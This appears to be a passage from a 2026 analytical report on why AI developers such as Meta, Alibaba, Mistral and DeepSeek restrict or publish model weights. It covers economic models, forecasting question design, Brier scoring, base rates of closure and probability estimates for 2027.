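*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a developer would restrict a model just to keep a customer, leaving aside differences in quality. In the first of its economic model's two periods, a developer sells access to a company that adapts the AI model for its own users. In the second, a rival offers an equally good AI model at a low price.

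The developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to be. Being more open makes its model cheaper to adapt, which encourages the customer to use it, but the published knowledge also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. Experience works in the developer's favour, because a customer that has used a model heavily can adapt the same family more cheaply next time. The customer stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

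where Q₁ is how much it used the model in the first period, k measures how much it saves from that experience, and η₁ is the developer's openness.

The developer has three sensible strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. Under Harvest, the developer charges a high fee, opens the model fully and lets the customer leave later. Under Defend, it also charges a high fee but restricts openness so that the customer stays. Under Dominate, it charges a low fee, and the extra use builds enough experience that the developer can be fairly open without losing the customer.

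The profits below use values from one of the paper's illustrations, in which the customer earns 5 per unit of use, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, the cost parameter c is 1, and full openness is 1.5.

| Strength of experience, k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

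At k = 0.20, for example, a developer using Defend can be at most 0.33 open without losing the customer. It sells 1.67 units at 2.5 each in the first period and 7.5 units at 0.5 each in the second, for a total profit of about 7.92. As experience becomes more valuable, the best level of openness drops sharply and then rises again. A company could therefore close a model and later reopen it without changing its views about safety.

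Alibaba's closed Max line resembles Defend, since cloud customers who had built on Qwen had some reason to stay. But the value of their experience with Qwen can't have changed much in the few days between Kimi K3's launch and Alibaba's promise to publish Qwen3.8. The quality of the free alternative had changed, which Xu and colleagues hold constant.

Mistral looks more like a company following the Dominate strategy, because it had roughly halved the price of Large 4 by the time it published the weights. Competition from cheaper Chinese models would also explain the price cut, and Xu and colleagues warn that observations like this can't establish which strategy a company is following.

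Meta fits worst, because it had almost no API customers to keep when it closed Muse Spark. Xu and colleagues mention Muse Spark as an example of a company choosing how open to be, but they don't test their theory on it.

In the theory, the developer controls the price of access however open the model is. Under a permissive licence, though, any host can charge less than the developer does. The hosting terms that Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral adopted in 2026 give developers back some control over price, so the theory may describe newer open models better than older ones.

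*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) makes the simpler assumption that a developer that opens its model gains only reputation, in proportion to how well the model performs. This fits Zhipu, which hoped to become famous as DeepSeek had, but not Moonshot, which tried to collect up to 30% of hosts' revenue.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

Sixteen cases are too few for reliable percentages, and they are not independent. Five developers account for ten of them, and a single release such as R1 or Kimi K3 affected several companies at once. The totals also depend on what counts as a separate case. For instance, listing Mistral's Medium 3 separately from Large would add another case attributed to revenue.

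Most of the important decisions, including Meta's decision to close Muse Spark, had several possible causes, so assigning each case to its best explanation makes the evidence look clearer than it is.

Companies' own explanations don't solve this problem. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that restricting a model protects subscription revenue, usage data and customers' dependence on the developer, whether or not it improves security. Companies that praise openness should be read with the same caution, because open release gains them users and weakens their competitors, while other people suffer much of the harm from misuse.

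When a developer decides never to release a model's weights, outsiders usually see only an ordinary closed launch. Meta hasn't announced a decision about Muse Spark 1.3, so it isn't in the table, though it may be one of the most important cases. The count may be too low for retreats caused mainly by safety. It may also be too low for those caused mainly by revenue, since a company has little reason to announce that it withheld a model to make money.

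It is also too early to tell whether the newest restrictions will last. By early December 2026, neither Moonshot nor Mistral had loosened its terms, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 was only four months old and Mistral's for Large 4 only five weeks old. Mistral had earlier taken 22 months to go from its first closed flagship to one under a fully permissive licence, and Alibaba had taken about 19 months to publish a Max model.

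## How to forecast the next restriction

Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 gave an 80% chance that Meta would "go closed" that year. Whether the forecaster was right depends on what "go closed" means.

| Meaning of "go closed in 2026" | Answer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta launches a flagship without its weights | Yes | Muse Spark, 8 April |
| Meta withholds a flagship's weights for 90 days | Yes | Muse Spark's weights were still private on 7 July |
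| Meta publishes no weights all year | No | Muse Glimmer, 10 August |
| Meta publishes no large model's weights all year | No | Muse Spark Open, 15 October |
| Meta's best model is closed at the end of the year | Probably yes | Muse Wonder was still closed in early December |

Even the first "yes" could be disputed. Two days before the launch, Mitchell reported that Meta planned to publish versions of its new models later, after checking their safety and deciding which parts to keep proprietary. In May, someone who had bet on "no" could have argued that Meta had only delayed the release.

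People have traded on a similar question. *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025), a register kept by the CFTC, a US regulator, lists a contract from the exchange Kalshi on whether Meta would release a language model without its weights before a set date. Judging by the contract's title alone, a minor closed model would count as much as a flagship.

### Writing a question with a clear answer

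A forecast can start by naming the developer and the official accounts where it posts weights. A good example is *When will Llama 4 Behemoth weights become publicly available?*, a question on Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money. The question excluded leaks, copies on other sites and models available only through an API. A compressed version would count if Meta published it, and so would a renamed model if Meta's documentation identified it as Behemoth. A download that required people to accept a licence first would also count.

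The question should next specify which model it covers. "Frontier" is a poor word for this, because people disagree about where the frontier is. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) wrote a question about frontier open-source models for the forecasting site Metaculus, which resolved it for 2024 and 2025 but annulled the part about 2026. Whatever the reason, people who had forecast 2026 got no score. It is safer to ask about the model that the developer calls its most capable. Names can also change, so Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?*, which also asked about Llama 4, accepted any model that a reasonable observer would consider the successor to Llama 3.

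A forecast needs a separate rule for which licence terms count as open. Manifold's *Which (if any) "big tech" companies will "open source" their AI models* separated weights with some restrictions, like those on Llama 2, from less restricted ones. Without such a rule, MiniMax's M2.7 could count as open because anyone can download it, or as closed because every business needs permission to use it.

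The deadline alone can decide whether a forecast is correct. In 2025 the betting site Polymarket ran two nearly identical questions on whether OpenAI would publish the weights of a reasoning model or a language model at least as advanced as GPT-3. Struct lists their deadlines as 30 June and 31 August. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, so a trader who correctly expected it to return to open weights that summer would have lost the first bet and won the second.

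Forecasting questions work best when they leave out motives. One Manifold question asked whether a major laboratory would return to opening frontier models "to win over the current US administration", and traders gave it a 15% chance in March 2026. The prediction came from State of AI, which said a strong hit would be a major laboratory releasing, or committing to release, a model at or near the frontier. Meta arguably did that in August, but nobody can settle whether it did so to win over the administration.

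A forecaster can check the download page to see whether a model's weights are available, because secondhand accounts often get this wrong. In July 2026 the investor Tunguz listed Muse Spark among recent open-source releases, although its weights were private. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) said that Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3 on 16 July, but nobody could download it until 11 days later.

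A better question about Meta would have been: "Between 1 January and 2 October 2026, will Meta launch a language model that it calls its most capable, and then not publish its weights through an official account within 90 days? Weights count as published under any licence if the public can download them." The answer is yes, and everyone could have agreed on it by 7 July.

### Forecasts about particular companies

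In March 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball predicted that DeepSeek would stop publishing its frontier models within "12 months, max". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned this prediction into a Manifold question, *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?*. Most of the question was carefully worded. It allowed DeepSeek three months after launching a model to publish the weights, and it defined both a "yes" and a "no".

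The Manifold question had the wrong dates, though. Ball's prediction allowed for DeepSeek to keep publishing for another year, but the question counted any suitable release from March 2025 onwards. Manifold resolved it "yes" that June, after DeepSeek had published an updated R1, but this didn't show whether Ball was right. Mowshowitz admitted to an "off by one" error and opened a new question with the dates moved by a year. DeepSeek then published V4-Pro in April 2026, about 13 months after Ball's prediction. Ball was therefore wrong, though the release came only a few weeks after his one-year limit.

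Forecasters did better on Meta. In July 2025, the month Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, Manifold showed a 75% chance that Meta would at some point deploy its best language model without releasing the weights. Meta did so nine months later. The question had no fixed deadline, so it was easier to get right than a forecast for a single year.

In August 2026 the technology writer Siegler guessed that Meta would keep its next frontier model closed if it was good enough, and use it to train a smaller open one. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, but is not known to have published a smaller model made from it.

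Forecasts about Chinese companies as a group are harder to score. In the summer of 2025, Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* expected Chinese open models to extend their lead over American ones unless Western investment changed a great deal. That was broadly right for the following year. In April 2026, ChinaTalk predicted nearly the opposite, that Chinese companies would close their best models because they needed money, and doubted that even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 would change this. By October, Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Alibaba had opened a Max model for the first time.

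ChinaTalk was right about the financial pressure and about several models, including Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which stayed closed. But it gave no probability or deadline, so there is no fair way to judge how wrong it was overall. One reader commented that this was the start of a years-long move towards a mixture of open and closed models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* made a similar forecast in July 2026. Moonshot technicians had told its author during a visit to China in May that the company's research team favoured open release and its marketing team wanted the revenue from a closed model. A mixture best describes what has happened so far, but it is also a very safe prediction because almost any year would fit it.

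### Has Beijing been about to end open releases?

Webster notes that people have speculated about restrictions on open weights since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Predictions became more frequent in July 2026, after reports that officials were discussing limits with AI companies. Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, who thought China might find open models too dangerous to release as they approached the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote on 24 July that the US and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to restrict open weights, and that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on its trade blacklist.

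Moonshot published Kimi K3 three days later. China's October draft gave open releases an automatic licence. By mid-October, the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation. In the 22 months after R1, no Chinese developer is known to have cancelled an open release because officials told it to.

Webster compares the expectation to an older habit among American political scientists, who kept asking why China had not become democratic as it grew richer. The comparison is fairer to people who have predicted a crackdown every few months than to Witzke, whose forecast depended on open models reaching a level they may not have reached yet. They could reach it soon. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027. Meta's first Muse Spark scored 155.

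### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. Write the forecast as a number p between 0 and 1, and the outcome as o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is

(p − o)²

and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The 80% forecast about Meta scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no, so the meaning of "go closed" matters far more to this forecaster's record than the difference between saying 70% and 80%.

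| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta will at some point deploy its best model without weights (Manifold, July 2025) | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| OpenAI will release another open language model by the end of 2026 (Manifold, March 2026) | 70% | None known by early December | 0.49 if it stays that way |
| The US will ban an open model by the end of 2026 (Polymarket, July 2026) | 17% | No ban known by early December | 0.03 if it stays that way |

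The last question, from Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?*, has unusually good rules. To count, a ban must take effect and must target ordinary public access, not just use by federal agencies. But people had traded only about $260 on it, so the 17% may reflect the opinion of one or two people.

Misstating a probability worsens a forecaster's score on average. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 10% or 50% can expect a worse score of 0.25. A single score means little, though. Ball's "12 months, max" could have meant a sensible 60% that turned out unlucky, or it could have meant near certainty.

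### A base rate from developer-years

Before looking at the news about a particular company, it helps to know how often companies like it have closed. A developer-year is one developer observed for one year. If developers closed k times in T developer-years of open release, the yearly rate is h = k/T, and the chance of a closure within t years is

1 − exp(−ht)

The count below runs from 1 January 2024 to 5 December 2026, but starts later for DeepSeek (at the release of R1) and Moonshot (at the release of Kimi K2). A developer counts as open while the public can download its most capable language model, under any licence. It closes when it launches a better model and withholds the weights for at least 90 days. It reopens when it publishes the weights of its best model.

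| Developer | Years open | Closures | Years closed | Reopenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 1.3 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moonshot | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Total | 10.2 | 4 | 7.8 | 4 |

The table excludes the Zhipu and OpenAI closures because both companies had stopped releasing the weights of their flagship models by the start of the count, or very close to it. Mistral has two closures because the table counts Medium 3 separately from Large.

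The closure rate is 4/10.2, or about 0.39 a year, which gives a 32% chance of closure within one year and 54% within two. The two-year figure is less than double because a company that closes in the first year can't close for the first time in the second. The reopening rate is 4/7.8, or about 0.51 a year, which gives a 40% chance within one year.

If both rates stayed constant, the long-run share of time that a developer's flagship was closed would be

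h_close/(h_close + h_open) = 0.39/(0.39 + 0.51) ≈ 43%

These numbers move a lot when one debatable case changes.

| Change | Closure within a year | Reopening within a year | Long-run share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| Treat Mistral's Medium 3 as a lesser model | 24% | 34% | 40% |
| Treat Muse Spark Open as Meta's reopening | 32% | 48% | 37% |
| Add Baidu | 37% | 38% | 49% |

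Baidu published ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025 and had a closed ERNIE 5.0 by April 2026. Stanford HAI says Baidu opened "some of its flagship models", so Baidu may never have been fully open by the rule used here.

Chance affects the estimate even more than coding does. With only four closures, the usual 95% interval for the yearly probability runs from about 10% to 63%. The formula also wrongly assumes that closures are independent and equally likely at any time. For example, Kimi K3 probably helped push both Alibaba and Meta back towards open release within a month.

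The biggest problem with the 32% average is that it mixes two kinds of company. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral account for all four closures, in a combined 5.5 years of open release, which gives a 52% chance a year. The three Chinese start-ups had none in a combined 4.7 years. They could still stop releasing weights, so a common correction is to add half a closure, which gives 0.5/4.7, or about a 10% chance a year. For DeepSeek, one of these start-ups, 10% is a much better starting point than 32%.

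### Updating on a late upload or a refused registration

A new piece of evidence should change the forecast according to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the evidence appears before a closure as before an ordinary release. The calculation uses odds, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9.

If a developer misses its promised date for releasing weights by more than a week, that is evidence it has given up on the release. A developer that has given up is certain to be that late, but developers that do publish are often late too. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice. Meta promised Muse Spark 1.2 in what Ars Technica reported as "the next few weeks" and took more than nine. Moonshot and Alibaba released Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max on schedule, and Mistral was two days late with Large 4. Two of these five releases (40%) were more than a week late, so the likelihood ratio for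 such a delay is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

Odds of 1 to 9 then become 2.5 to 9, and the probability of closure rises from 10% to 22%. Publication is still much more likely. A six-month delay would justify a higher likelihood ratio, because very few developers who intend to publish take that long.

The spring of 2026 shows why forecasters should avoid overreacting to delayed releases. A minor news site, AI Productivity, ran an article about the delays. *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) listed six delayed models and suggested regulatory pressure as one explanation. At least two of them, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax's M2.7, did come out as open weights. Alibaba published only smaller versions of a third, Qwen3.6.

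A refused registration under China's draft export controls is harder to weigh as evidence, because no such refusal is known. Suppose officials refused to register an open release by MiniMax. A forecaster assessing DeepSeek might guess that such a refusal has a 20% chance of happening in a year when DeepSeek goes on to withhold its flagship, and a 4% chance in a year when it publishes. The ratio would be 5, and DeepSeek's probability of closure would rise from 10% to 36%. If the second guess were 10% instead of 4%, the ratio would be 2 and the probability would rise to only 18%. Writing these guesses down before the event reduces the temptation to fit them to the news.

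The same evidence should count only once. If MiniMax's upload is late because officials refused to register it, multiplying the odds by one ratio for the refusal and another for the delay would overstate the change.

### Five questions for 2027

The probabilities below are this report's estimates, made on 5 December 2026. In every question, a flagship is a language model that the developer calls its most capable at launch. Weights count as published if the public can download them from an official account under any licence, even if the version is text-only.

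| Question | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| Will DeepSeek launch a flagship between 1 January and 2 October 2027 and leave its weights unpublished 90 days later? | 20% |
| Will Alibaba do the same, over the same period? | 45% |
| Will Moonshot publish the weights of its first flagship of 2027 within 30 days of launch? | 75% |
| Will Meta publish the weights of Muse Wonder by 31 December 2027? | 30% |
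| Will Chinese officials stop a company from publishing a model's weights by 31 December 2027? | 15% |

The first two questions resolve "no" if the company launches no flagship in the period. The Moonshot question is void if the company launches no flagship by 1 December. The last question needs confirmation from the government, the developer or at least two of Reuters, Bloomberg and the Financial Times. A delay of a few days would not count.

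**The forecast for DeepSeek is 20%.** The base rate for start-ups is 10%, and DeepSeek's new conditions for publishing its most capable models roughly double the odds, which gives 18%. The increase is modest because ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also reaffirmed its commitment to open weights in the same document. In a passage Willison quotes, DeepSeek placed V4-Pro three to six months behind the leading closed models, so its next flagship may avoid the strictest tier. A staged release under the middle tier could still take more than 90 days.

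**Alibaba has an estimated 45% chance of withholding a flagship model's weights.** The base rate for Meta, Alibaba and Mistral is 52%. Alibaba kept its Max models closed for 19 months, and it launches flagships often enough to have several chances to withhold one. The estimate is a little below the base rate because Alibaba's new licence lets it charge large hosts, and because a closed Max model would probably have to compete with a free one from Moonshot or Z.ai.

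**Moonshot has a 75% chance of releasing its next model's weights within 30 days.** It took 11 days to publish Kimi K3's weights, and it still needs other companies to host its models. But 30 days is a tight limit, and two of the five promised releases above were more than a week late. The planned share sale could also give the marketing team a stronger argument for keeping the next model closed longer.

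**Meta** has a 30% chance of publishing Muse Wonder's weights by the end of 2027. It published Muse Spark 1.2 only after launching better models, and Muse Wonder will probably be old enough to publish by then too. But Willison reports that Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder level with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which makes it much more capable than any model Meta has opened. Meta has not announced a decision even on the weaker Muse Spark 1.3. It could also skip Muse Wonder and publish a newer, smaller model, as Siegler's guess suggests.

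**Chinese officials, 15%.** Officials are not known to have blocked a release in almost two years, and adding half an event to that record gives about 23% for one year. Officials could block a release with a phone call that nobody reports, which lowers the chance of a confirmed "yes". Stronger Chinese models raise it. If Sentinel is right about March 2027, officials will have to make kinds of decisions that year that they have not faced before.

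The answers will be correlated. A single order from Beijing could stop DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot from releasing weights, and a forecaster who missed it would get several questions wrong for the same reason.
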